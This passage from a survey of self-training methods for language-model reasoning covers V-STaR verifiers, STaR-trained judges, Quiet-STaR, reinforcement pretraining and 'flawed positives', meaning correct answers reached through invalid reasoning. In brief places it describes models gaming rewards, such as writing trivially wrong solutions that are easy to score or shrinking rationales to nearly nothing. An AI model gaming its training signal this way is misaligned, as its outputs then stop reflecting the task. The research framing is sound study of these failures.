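| V-STaR, one round | Human solutions and correct attempts, one round | 48 attempts per problem from one generator | 64 |
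| V-STaR | Human solutions and correct attempts, three rounds | 16 attempts per problem from each of three generators | 64 |

V-STaR scored 6 to 17 points higher than multi-sample STaR and the verifier-only method on the two mathematics tests, and 4 to 12 points higher on the two code tests. But multi-sample STaR made one attempt at each problem, while V-STaR's verifier chose the best of 64. The two methods train their generators on the same kind of data, so V-STaR's whole advantage over STaR comes from choosing among candidates, and it should do no better with a single attempt per problem.

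The comparisons between verifiers are fairer because all choose from 64 candidates. Three rounds beat one round with the same total of 48 attempts per problem. When Hosseini and colleagues took all the verifier's data from the third generator, accuracy on GSM8K was 2 points lower, even though this variant used more samples. The verifier may benefit from seeing the mistakes of weaker generators as well as those of the strongest.

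Majority voting takes the most common final answer. V-STaR did much better than majority voting on GSM8K with up to 64 candidates, though its lead shrank slightly beyond that. In one problem, 20 chickens each get three cups of feed a day, and the flock has already eaten 15 cups in one meal and 25 in another. The problem asks how many cups the flock needs in its last meal. The most common answer was 2, from dividing the 40 cups already eaten by the number of chickens. The verifier's top candidate subtracted 40 from the daily total of 60 and correctly answered 20. Majority voting also doesn't work for choosing between programs, because they have no short final answer to count.

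The older type of outcome-trained verifier did worse than the DPO one when trained on the same data. On GSM8K, it couldn't make effective use of more than four candidates. The gap may be due as much to the training set-up as to DPO, because Hosseini and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. This model beat a DPO verifier but only matched or slightly beat an outcome-trained one, so DPO's advantage may not carry over to other set-ups.

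Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates, and accuracy levelled off at about 16. The 7-billion-parameter model with V-STaR beat LLaMA2 70B, prompted with eight examples, on GSM8K. It also matched CodeLLaMA 34B on MBPP (55%) and came close to it on HumanEval (48%). However, generating 64 candidates with a 7-billion-parameter model uses roughly six times the computation of generating one of the same length with a 70-billion-parameter model, before counting the verifier. Generating only 16 lowers the ratio to about 1.6.

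### Using the verifier to choose training data

The verifier could also help during training by selecting the best of the correct solutions for the next round. Hosseini and colleagues tried this on MBPP. They sampled 64 programs per problem, kept at most eight of the correct ones, chosen by verifier score, and added an equal number of incorrect ones to the verifier's data. After three rounds, the generator solved 46.3% of the test problems with one attempt and 53.2% with the verifier choosing from 64. They concluded that this gave no substantial gain over the simpler method, though they tested it only on MBPP and with one way of sampling.

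One possible reason is that the verifier never trains on a comparison between two correct solutions, so its scores may rank them poorly. In the same run, at least one of ten attempts was correct on 69.6% of the tasks, so a perfect verifier would have done much better with ten candidates than this one did with 64.

### What the labels leave out

The verifier's labels come from final answers, or from tests for code, so a rationale that reaches the correct answer with at least one invalid or missing step (a *flawed positive*) is labelled correct. DPO may pair a flawed positive with a solution that takes a sound approach but makes one slip in the last line, and would then train the verifier to prefer the flawed positive. A verifier can therefore get very good at predicting which solutions end correctly without being good at recognising valid reasoning.

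*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) reports that verifiers become significantly better at telling valid rationales from flawed ones if the correct-answer examples they train on also have valid rationales. The method finds such examples without human help by having the model that wrote the solutions compare them in pairs over several rounds and keeping the winners. On three question-answering benchmarks, verifiers trained on these solutions did better than ones trained in the usual way. The quality of the selection is limited by the model's own judgement.

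### Training a judge's reasoning with STaR

The verifiers in V-STaR give a score without any written reasoning. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) applied the STaR loop to judging. Its judge, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a question and two responses, writes a rationale, and chooses a response. The answer filter keeps the rationale if the choice matches the label in the data. A second version, STaR-DPO, trains the model on pairs of rationales for the same comparison, one leading to the right choice and one to the wrong one.

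The judges were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 labelled pairs of responses to general requests, and were also tested on RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety. For the judges that write rationales, the verdict was the majority vote over 32 samples.

| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason, no training | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| STaR, trained on correct choices only | 67.4% | 77.1% |
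| STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% |
| Trained to choose without a rationale | 73–74% | 78.9% |

The plain filter did not raise accuracy, while adding the rejected rationales raised it on both tests. Luck probably explains part of this, because a judge that guesses between two options is right half the time. Suppose a judge with 68% accuracy reasons soundly in 36% of cases and guesses in the other 64%. Its guesses are right in 32% of all cases, so 47% of the rationales that pass the filter (32 of every 68) pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues also observed that filtering rationales by a yes-or-no verdict often leaves poor ones in.

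Written reasoning helped most on unfamiliar material. STaR-DPO was trained on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, code and logic problems. It scored 90.2% on new examples from that set, slightly below the roughly 94% scored by judges trained without rationales. But on the reasoning part of RewardBench, it scored 87.2%, compared with 70.8% for the best judge trained without rationales and 76.6% for the untrained model.

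Mahan and colleagues also tried rationales written with the correct choice as a hint. A judge trained on them matched STaR-DPO on both training sets but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect the hinted rationales were too different from what the model would write by itself.

Zhang and colleagues had more success when the hint was a reference solution to the problem, which the model saw while writing its check of another solution. They kept the checks with a correct verdict and removed the reference before training. This improved the verifier, possibly because a reference solution helps the model locate a mistake, whereas a model given the verdict only has to justify it. In one test problem, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution took 20% off 10 dollars instead of 20. An outcome-trained verifier gave it a score of 0.999,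 while the verifier that wrote out its reasoning gave it 0.0015.

Using that verifier to select among Gemini 1.0 Pro's candidate solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, which the verifier had not been trained on, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%.

### Verifiers trained by reinforcement learning

More recent methods train one model both to solve problems and to check solutions. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reuses the model's attempts from reinforcement learning to also train it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each solution is correct. With 512 candidates per problem, this model scored 4 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained with the same reinforcement learning but prompted, not trained, to judge solutions.

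Training a model to verify solutions can make it worse at solving problems. With GRPO, giving more weight to verification raised the accuracy of the verdicts from about 50%, which is chance, to 80%, but lowered the model's accuracy at solving problems from about 54% to 35%. With another reinforcement-learning method, an intermediate weight gave good results on both. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) found no such drop when using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write verdicts with explanations. The model's accuracy at solving AIME 2024 problems was 77% before training and 78% after, whereas V-STaR's verifier lost its ability to solve problems.

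*$V_1$* (2026) jointly trains a model to write solutions and to score its own solutions in pairs, which worked better than scoring them one at a time. If both solutions in a pair could be wrong, the model might start writing empty or trivially wrong solutions, because these are easy to score correctly. The method therefore uses only pairs with at least one correct solution.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a method closer to STaR, in which the model judges one of its own solutions and earns a reward if its verdict matches a label derived from the reference answer. Flawed positives therefore affect the judge's training too. When a solution reaches the right answer through an invalid step, the judge earns the full reward for accepting it and nothing for finding the mistake and rejecting it.

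## Quiet-STaR and thoughts trained to predict text

STaR and the methods that followed it need problems with known answers or tests, which most text doesn't have. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) replaces the answer with the text that comes next, which every passage in a document has except the last. The model writes a short passage, called a *thought*, after every token of an ordinary web page, and training favours thoughts that make the following words easier to predict. For instance, if a proof skips a step, a thought that supplies it should help the model predict the next line.

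A perfect language model would gain nothing from generating thoughts before it predicts text, because it would already give every continuation the right probability. Real models do better on mathematics problems when they work in steps, and Quiet-STaR assumes that doing so also helps them predict some ordinary text.

### A thought after every token

Each training passage has 256 tokens, so writing the thoughts one at a time would be very slow. However, a single run of a language model over a passage gives next-token probabilities at every position, which is enough to pick the first token of all 256 thoughts at once. For the text "the cat sat", the model might pick "yes" at the start, "orange" after "the", "saw" after "cat" and "down" after "sat". Each word is a possible continuation of the text before it, but the four words don't form a single text that the model could continue.

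The solution is an attention mask, which controls which tokens the model can use when it computes the next one. Each thought token can use the text before the thought and the earlier tokens of the same thought, but not the other thoughts. Every run then adds one token to each thought, so 12 runs produce a 12-token thought at every position.

Two new tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. The model learns their numerical representations during training, starting from the representation of the dash, which writers often use for a pause. The program inserts both tokens, so the model can't control when a thought starts or how long it is.

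### Mixing the two predictions

At first, thoughts make predictions worse, because the model has never seen text interrupted in this way. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a small network, the mixing head, which compares the model's internal state before and after the thought and produces a weight $w$. If $u^{\text{base}}$ are the scores for the next token without the thought and $u^{\text{thought}}$ the scores with it, the final scores are

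$$u^{\text{talk}} = (1-w)\,u^{\text{base}} + w\,u^{\text{thought}}$$

When $w$ is 0, the thought has no effect. This protects the model from bad thoughts, but even a thought that predicted the text perfectly would then get no reward. Without the mixing head, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its accuracy on other tasks did not improve.

### The reward

The model writes several thoughts at each position. Let $X$ be the next few tokens of the real text, $p_k(X)$ the probability that the mixed prediction gives them after thought $k$, and $\bar p(X)$ the average of this probability over the thoughts at that position. The reward is

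$$r_k = \log p_k(X) - \log \bar p(X)$$

In one training text, the words "magnesium nitride can be" come before "formed by heating the metal". Suppose that one thought recalls the chemical reaction and gives the continuation a probability of 0.04, while another is irrelevant and gives it 0.01. The average is 0.025, so the rewards are $\log 1.6$, or about 0.47, and $\log 0.4$, or about −0.92. (Zelikman and colleagues also describe the method as subtracting the mean reward. Averaging the logarithms in that way would give 0.69 and −0.69.)

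A policy-gradient update then makes the first thought more likely, in proportion to its reward. The second thought has no effect, because Zelikman and colleagues dropped negative rewards to make training more stable, though they note that this may introduce some bias. The update therefore ignores below-average thoughts, much as the answer filter discards wrong attempts.

The reward covers several tokens so that it depends less on the exact next word. Looking more than one token ahead added 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.3 on GSM8K, but looking more than two ahead added nothing more. The reward also compares thoughts with each other, so the better of two useless thoughts gets a positive reward. Zelikman and colleagues tried instead rewarding the improvement over no thought, but accuracy was about 3 points lower on CommonsenseQA and 0.5 lower on GSM8K.

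### Results with Mistral 7B

Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an openly available model, on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. They also tried training it on C4, a collection of general web text. The model then answered benchmark questions without worked examples or any training on the benchmarks. It answered directly, with no written rationale, so its only reasoning was in the hidden thoughts.

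| Text used for Quiet-STaR training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| C4 | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |

Longer thoughts gave higher accuracy, but the scores are low, partly because answering GSM8K problems directly is hard. Before Quiet-STaR training, the model solved 40.6% of a sample of 128 problems when it wrote out its reasoning and the final answer was chosen by majority vote over eight attempts. Adding hidden thoughts during the written reasoning raised this to 47.7%, a difference of about nine problems, which could be partly chance.

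Zelikman and colleagues printed five solutions from each model to a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The untrained model reached the right answer, 18 dollars, once. The Quiet-STaR model reached it four times, in shorter and more orderly steps. In its remaining solution, it got stuck repeating a line. But one of its correct solutions first states that Janet sells all 16 eggs, then calculates that she sells nine.

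Averaged over all tokens, the thoughts hardly improved prediction. Most words don't need a thought. After "the person is run-", for example, a good model already predicts "ing". The gains came on a small share of difficult tokens, often where recalling something helped, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. This probably explains why training on C4, which has fewer such tokens, helped less than training on OpenWebMath.

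In several runs, benchmark accuracy rose and later fell during training. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the role of the thoughts may change, since training does not optimize them for the benchmarks. A developer would therefore still need some problems with known answers, at least to decide when to stop training.

Pause tokens are a simpler way to give a model more computation. The model reads a meaningless token after each real one, in place of a whole thought. Zelikman and colleagues cite earlier results in which fine-tuning with pause tokens raised CommonsenseQA accuracy only from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered GSM8K accuracy. The comparison with Quiet-STaR is loose, because the pause-token models were trained on the benchmark tasks and started from a lower score. Still, the results agree with Wei and colleagues' finding that a row of dots does not work as a substitute for a rationale.

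### Fast Quiet-STaR

The main practical problem is speed, because the model writes a whole thought before each word of its output. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, measured 52.7 seconds to produce 128 tokens with 16-token thoughts, versus 3.2 seconds without thoughts. Training directly with shorter thoughts is faster but loses much of the gain. *Fast Quiet-STaR* instead shortens the thoughts in stages, from 16 tokens to 12 and then 8, starting each stage from the model trained in the previous one.

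They then trained a version that writes no thoughts. Training starts from the model with 8-token thoughts, and the reward depends on how well the new version predicts each token compared with that model. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and two other commonsense tests.

| Method | Thought length | Time for 128 tokens (Mistral) | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
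| Original model | – | 3.2 s | 32.0% | 48.7% |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 52.7 s | 39.2% | 57.5% |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 33.0 s | 34.5% | 49.3% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 33.0 s | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, no thoughts | – | 3.2 s | 41.0% | 54.4% |

The version without thoughts did about as well as the one with 8-token thoughts. So most of the benefit doesn't require the model to write thoughts when it answers, although writing them during training may still have helped. Part of the gain may also come from longer training, since the last version had about 250 training steps across all its stages, while plain Quiet-STaR had 100. With Qwen2.5, the original method with 16-token thoughts remained the most accurate.

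### Rewarding reasoning during pretraining

Since 2025, several groups have applied the same idea to much longer thoughts and stronger models. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) calls the use of reinforcement signals in pretraining a "nascent thread". The methods differ mainly in what counts as a good prediction.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use the strictest reward rule in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. Their model reasons at length before predicting the next token, and the reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the text and 0 otherwise. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that already wrote long rationales and trained it on competition problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that a small model could easily predict.

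Before training, the model predicted text much less accurately when it reasoned first. On the easiest of three groups of test tokens, its accuracy was 41.6% when it predicted directly and 3.3% when it reasoned first. After training, its accuracy with reasoning was 45.1%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. The trained model and the original model were then given the same further training with RLVR, after which they scored 58.3% and 52.7%, respectively, on 200 questions with checkable answers.

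Exact matching rejects a prediction that has the right meaning but different words. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model predicted a whole sentence, and a second model judged whether it meant the same as the real one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions, improved from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6% to 27.2% on AIME 2024. When RLVR was added afterward, the advantage over RLVR alone on AIME 2024 shrank to 2.3 points (29.9% compared with 27.6%). The training data also included selected mathematics questions with answers, so the gains in mathematics did not come from plain text alone.

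Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, stayed closer to Quiet-STaR but measured each thought against having no thought. For context $x_{<t}$, next token $x_t$ and thought $c$, the reward is

$$r(c) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't think. If a thought raises the probability of the next token from 0.2 to 0.5, it earns $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92. On average, the reward equals the reduction in prediction error due to the thought.

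This training on 1 billion tokens of text raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After all three versions had the same fine-tuning and RLVR, the model given this training scored 42.5%, the original model 39.3%, and the model given ordinary pretraining 39.9%.

Thinking takes a lot of computation. The standard set-up used 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so the model could generate more than 32,000 tokens for a reward on one token of text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. Even so, their method scored 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary pretraining that used the same amount of computation and 35 times as much text. With computation matched, it also scored higher than the exact-match reward of Dong and colleagues, 42.9% to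 35.7%.

A 12-billion-parameter model improved much more, from 42.8% to 61.3%. However, its lead over the ordinarily trained model fell from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both went through fine-tuning and RLVR. Later training would therefore probably have taught the model much of what it gained early, such as how to answer test questions in the expected form.

Other methods get help from a larger model. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, first had a 120-billion-parameter model insert thoughts into web text and fine-tuned smaller models on the result. The smaller models then wrote their own thoughts and continuations, and the large model judged whether each continuation matched the original. After a final stage of RLVR, Llama-3-8B averaged 38.4% on five tests, compared with 16.5% when the earlier training used plain text. Using only the larger model's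 thoughts gave 34.8%, so most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model.

Qwen3-8B, which was much better to begin with, gained almost nothing. Its average over the five tests fell from 59.0% to 42.9% after training on the inserted thoughts, then recovered to 59.5% with reinforcement learning.

### When the best thought is almost no thought

Rewarding prediction can also teach a model to stop thinking. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, rewarded each rationale by the log-probability the model gave to a reference answer after writing it. On MATH, where answers are short, this worked about as well as a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Llama 3.2 3B reached 43.3% with the log-probability reward and 42.7% with the 1-or-0 reward. With the log-probability reward, its rationales shortened early in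 training, then recovered to about 300 tokens.

On written proofs, the same model's rationales shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting marks. Its predictions were then only as good as those of a model fine-tuned on the proofs without rationales. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues penalised short rationales, the rationales stayed long but the predictions got worse. At the start of training, longer rationales tended to go with lower probabilities for the reference text, which explains the initial push towards short ones but not why the rationales never recovered on proofs when they did on MATH.

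One possibility is that a long proof gives the model enough room to reason while predicting the proof itself. Another is that the training was too short. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a similar reward beat ordinary fine-tuning on long answers after roughly ten times as much training.

### Flawed thoughts that predict well

The answer filter compares a rationale's conclusion with an answer that somebody has usually checked, whereas a text-prediction reward depends on how well a thought predicts whatever the author wrote, including mistakes. Suppose a student on a web forum writes that 7 × 8 = 54. A thought that works out 56 makes "54" harder to predict, while a thought that makes the student's mistake makes it easier, so training favours the mistake. A thought that relies on a stereotype can also earn a reward if the text relies on it. Zelikman and colleagues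 acknowledge that nothing in the method prevents harmful or biased reasoning if it is useful to the model.

Luck affects Quiet-STaR differently than it affects training on multiple-choice questions, where a guess gets full credit one time in five. In Quiet-STaR, an irrelevant thought changes the prediction only slightly, so its reward is usually small. These small rewards would tend to cancel out over many passages if negative ones counted. Because Quiet-STaR drops negative rewards, irrelevant thoughts are still reinforced somewhat whenever they happen to score above average.

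Thoughts can also help the model predict text without containing much reasoning. The real thought in the magnesium example is an equation that breaks off before naming the product and leaves out the three magnesium atoms needed for each nitrogen molecule. It still helped the model predict that the next words would be about heating the metal. Another useful thought paraphrased the words that came next. The model trained by Dong and colleagues produced a long thought about a lesson on vectors. It considered which words commonly follow "we can go over some" and suggested "examples", "steps" and "methods". This is a sensible way to guess the next word, but it involves no reasoning about vectors.

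*From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) similarly criticizes next-token prediction as only a proxy for reasoning well, and its method instead rewards success on tasks with checkable answers. Using a model as the judge doesn't solve the problem, at least as Li and colleagues and Tan and colleagues do it, because their judges compare the predicted text with the real text without seeing the reasoning behind the prediction.

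## Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning

A flawed positive is a rationale that reaches the correct answer even though at least one of its steps is invalid or missing. Most papers call it a false positive. A step is invalid if it is false, or if it doesn't follow from the question, the earlier steps and common knowledge. A step is missing if the conclusion depends on it and a competent reader could not easily supply it. Deciding what a reader could easily supply takes judgement, and studies that judge this differently get very different rates of flawed positives.

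### What does not count

A valid solution may take a completely different approach from the reference solution. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a MATH problem that asks for the speed of a particle whose position at time $t$ is $(3\sin\frac{t}{4}, 3\cos\frac{t}{4})$. The particle goes around a circle of radius 3 every $8\pi$ units of time, so the reference solution divides the circumference, $6\pi$, by $8\pi$ to get 3/4. Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical text, instead differentiated the position and calculated the length of the resulting vector, which is also 3/4.

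A solution may also skip steps too obvious to matter, such as stating that a dozen is 12 when converting 8 dozen cookies to 96. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a response with a more serious omission. Given an AIME problem about sums over pairs of subsets, Llama 3.1 70B listed seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carried out none of them. It still gave the correct answer, 245. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so this was probably not a lucky guess. The model may have remembered the answer from its training data.

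Finally, a rationale can be valid even if the model did not rely on it. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could settle on an answer immediately and then write a rationale to justify it. Whether it did so depends on its internal processing, whereas a flawed positive is a fault in the text that a reader can find without knowing how the model produced it.

### Rationales that STaR kept

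Zelikman and colleagues collected examples of poor CommonsenseQA rationales from their experiments. All of them end in the correct answer, so they would pass the filter.

| Fault | Question | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | What might someone get from learning about science? | Increased knowledge | "Learning about science would increase knowledge." |
| Assuming the answer | A singer's foot got caught on a wire, and he had a small what? | Stumble | The answer must be something that would make the singer stumble. |
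| Giving no reason | Where can one gain knowledge, other than school or from text? | Meeting | – |
| Asserting a fact about a named person | James loved climbing. What emotion might he feel from heights? | Exhilaration | "James would feel exhilaration from heights." |
| True but irrelevant | A squirrel ran up to its home. Where is the small dog likely to be barking up? | Tree | "Squirrels are not small dogs." |

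The science rationale is the mildest case. Its claim is true and supports the answer, but the rationale gives no reason to prefer "increased knowledge" to "see things differently", another of the choices. The blotter example in STaR's prompt has almost the same form, but it adds a fact that isn't in the question, that blotters are designed to absorb liquids.

The first premise of the singer rationale already contains the answer, so the argument would work equally well for any other choice. The James rationale includes a claim about how he feels, but the only information about him in the question is that he loves climbing. A general statement that people who love climbing tend to find heights exhilarating would have supported the answer and might help with other questions. The squirrel rationale is missing the premise that squirrels live in trees.

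Most of these faults are omissions, which a checker looking only for false statements would miss. The catalogue also includes hint short-cutting, where the model gives the answer marked in the hint regardless of what its rationale supports.

### What people thought of the rationales

Zelikman and colleagues also tested whether STaR improved rationales for questions the model could already answer. They chose 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both with few-shot prompting and after STaR training without hints. Each of 20 crowdworkers saw ten of these questions and ranked three rationales for each by how well they justified the correct answer. One rationale came from the prompted model, one from the trained model and one from a person, and they were shown in random order.

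The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one than below it (p = 0.039). With 200 comparisons, that would be about 113 to 87. They were 74% more likely to prefer the STaR rationale to the human one, but many of the human rationales, which came from an earlier crowdsourced collection, were very poor. For example, the rationale for why fungus grows in a cave was "Rivers flow trough valleys". Zelikman and colleagues don't take the preference for STaR over human rationales as a sign of human-level reasoning.

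The printed rationales suggest one reason for the preference over few-shot prompting. About a dozen of the 50 few-shot rationales give no reason for their answer, compared with one of the STaR rationales. But the reasons given are not always valid, and in one example the trained model reversed cause and effect. Asked what happens when someone makes a pig of themselves at breakfast, it wrote that the answer must be a feeling that would cause this, that people who feel full are likely to stop eating, and that the answer is therefore "full stomach".

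The wording resembles an example in the prompt about the feelings that lead to divorce, where it makes sense. The trained model used it for several questions it didn't fit, including one asking what ignorance is often equated with ("bliss").

The study can't show how many of the rationales were valid, because ranking three rationales only shows which is best. The workers also knew the official answer and had instructions to accept it even if another choice seemed more reasonable. Since both models had answered every question in the sample correctly, it leaves out the questions that GPT-J learned to answer through training.

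### Why the answer format matters

Suppose a model reasons soundly in a share $s$ of its attempts and always gets those right, while its flawed attempts reach the right answer with probability $g$. The share of flawed positives among the rationales that pass the filter is then

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

The table applies this to a weak model and a strong one. The 30% for word similarity is roughly the accuracy that simple tricks reach on CommonsenseQA, and the 1% for numbers is only an illustration.

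| Answer format | Flawed attempts that are right ($g$) | Flawed share of kept rationales, $s$ = 30% | Flawed share, $s$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 54% | 11% |
| Five choices, using word similarity | 30% | 41% | 7% |
| Five choices, guessing blindly | 20% | 32% | 5% |
| A number | 1% | 2% | 0.2% |

Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor rationales, and they leave open how to filter these out. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes the same problem in a newer medical model, which was trained with GRPO only on multiple-choice questions and could reach the correct letter through completely illogical reasoning.

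Numerical answers are safer, but some questions ask for so little information that a mistake doesn't change the answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to find the whole-number part of $\sqrt[3]{4} + \sqrt[3]{2} + 1$. It calculated the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part of both is 3. In another, the model had to find the last digit of a tower of powers made of twenty-four 24s. It used a tower of only four 24s, which also ends in 6.

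### Rates on mathematics problems

In an early measurement, Lewkowycz and colleagues had the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva solve 20 MATH problems from each difficulty level, with one greedy solution per problem. They read the solutions by hand and counted a correct answer as a false positive if the reasoning was incorrect or incomplete.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average |
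|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed share of correct answers | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The average is low partly because the model solved more of the easy problems, which therefore count for more. The figures for single levels are rough because each is based on at most 20 solutions. The 30% at level 5, for example, represents at most six flawed solutions.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested 256 attempts per problem, and at least one attempt reached the correct answer on 84.5% of problems (pass@256). They inspected cases where majority voting failed and only one attempt was correct, and estimated that 30% of those attempts reached the answer through flawed reasoning. Excluding such false positives, they estimated pass@256 at more than 68%.

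Rare successes matter in self-training because it samples many attempts to find them. TRICE keeps training on a stored success until the model finds another, and GRPO gives a correct attempt the most weight when all the others in its group are wrong. If the only correct attempt used flawed reasoning, both methods strongly reinforce that reasoning.

Sampling more attempts doesn't solve the problem of flawed reasoning that reaches correct answers. Suppose 20% of attempts at a problem are sound and correct, and 5% are flawed and correct. Then 80% of the attempts that pass the filter are sound, however many attempts the model makes. On a harder problem, where the rates are 1% and 1%, only half are sound. Additional attempts mostly add correct answers to hard problems, so the overall share of flawed reasoning among the attempts that pass tends to rise.

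*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* examines false positives in code, which are wrong programs that pass an incomplete set of tests. It argues that resampling can't lower the chance that an accepted program is wrong, which limits how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one.

Wang and colleagues tested repeated sampling on math problems from MATH, AIME and the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH. They used general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 to 72 billion. In the main comparisons, a reward model chose the best of up to 256 solutions, and people then checked the chosen solutions step by step for missing steps, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. They could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

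The smallest Qwen model answered 25 of the 90 AIME problems correctly, but four of those solutions (16%) were flawed. Llama 3.1 70B, though much larger, had a higher rate of flawed solutions among its correct answers because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors. For the largest Qwen model, this rate rose with the difficulty of the problem set. Sampling more solutions raised accuracy, but the gap between the automatic and hand-checked scores remained.

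Flawed positives were also much more common under pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts reaches the correct answer, than among the solutions that the reward model chose. Pass@*k* therefore overstates how many more problems a better selection method could solve. Some researchers now check rare successes separately. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), if 32 or fewer of a model's 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem reached the correct answer, GPT-5 compared the reasoning in those attempts with several human-written solutions and rejected any attempt whose reasoning it judged invalid.

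The main experiments of Wang and colleagues did not include models that write long rationales, so the rates they found may not apply to such models. *Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) also reports that flawed positives are common in models trained with outcome rewards.

### Newer models and the difficulty of checking them

The most recent measurement comes from physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 questions, none multiple-choice, from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the correct answer, and 24 of these (16%) contained a false step. Any false claim counted, even in an approach the model later abandoned, but omitted steps did not.

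Most of the false steps had little effect. The table shows how they related to the answer, and how often eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, flagged an error in the solution without seeing the correct answer.

| Role of the false step | Solutions | Average share of models that flagged an error |
|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned approach, or corrected later | 8 | 45% |
| In a side remark | 7 | 45% |
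| Numerical or algebraic error that did not change the answer | 7 | 57% |
| In the main argument for the answer | 2 | 88% |

If only the last row is counted, the rate falls from 16% to about 1%. One of these two solutions concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down, and the model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

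This makes it hard to compare the studies. Wang and colleagues' annotators could have ignored many of the errors in the first three rows as minor, but they counted the miscalculated cube roots, which did not change the answer either. The kind of error matters for self-training because a wrong side remark probably does less harm as a training example than an argument that doesn't support its conclusion.

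People also disagree about where the errors are. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. In 79% of cases, the two sets agreed on whether a solution contained an error. When both identified a step, the steps matched only about half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer. A filter that uses such an answer would keep reasoning that reproduces the mistake and discard reasoning that avoids it.

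Automatic checking is therefore needed, but so far it has not been reliable. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o on 453 human-checked solutions, and all three were poor at identifying those that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Newer models are better. Without seeing the correct answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the physics solutions that contained an error and wrongly flagged only 4% of those that did not. But most of the errors were in solutions with wrong answers, which an answer filter would already have removed.

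Giving the checker the correct answer mainly helps it catch solutions with wrong answers. In Yeadon and colleagues' tests, the eight models flagged an average of 30 percentage points more of these solutions when given the answer. They flagged 8 points fewer of the solutions that reached a correct answer despite a false step, although this could be chance. Only solutions with correct answers remain after filtering, and on these the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on flawed and sound solutions) was 58.6% without the answer and 59.7% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

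## Does answer filtering favour sound reasoning?

Flawed positives pass the answer filter, but sound rationales usually pass it more often. This is the basis of an argument that training on filtered rationales should improve a model's reasoning even though nobody checks the steps. The argument has three premises:

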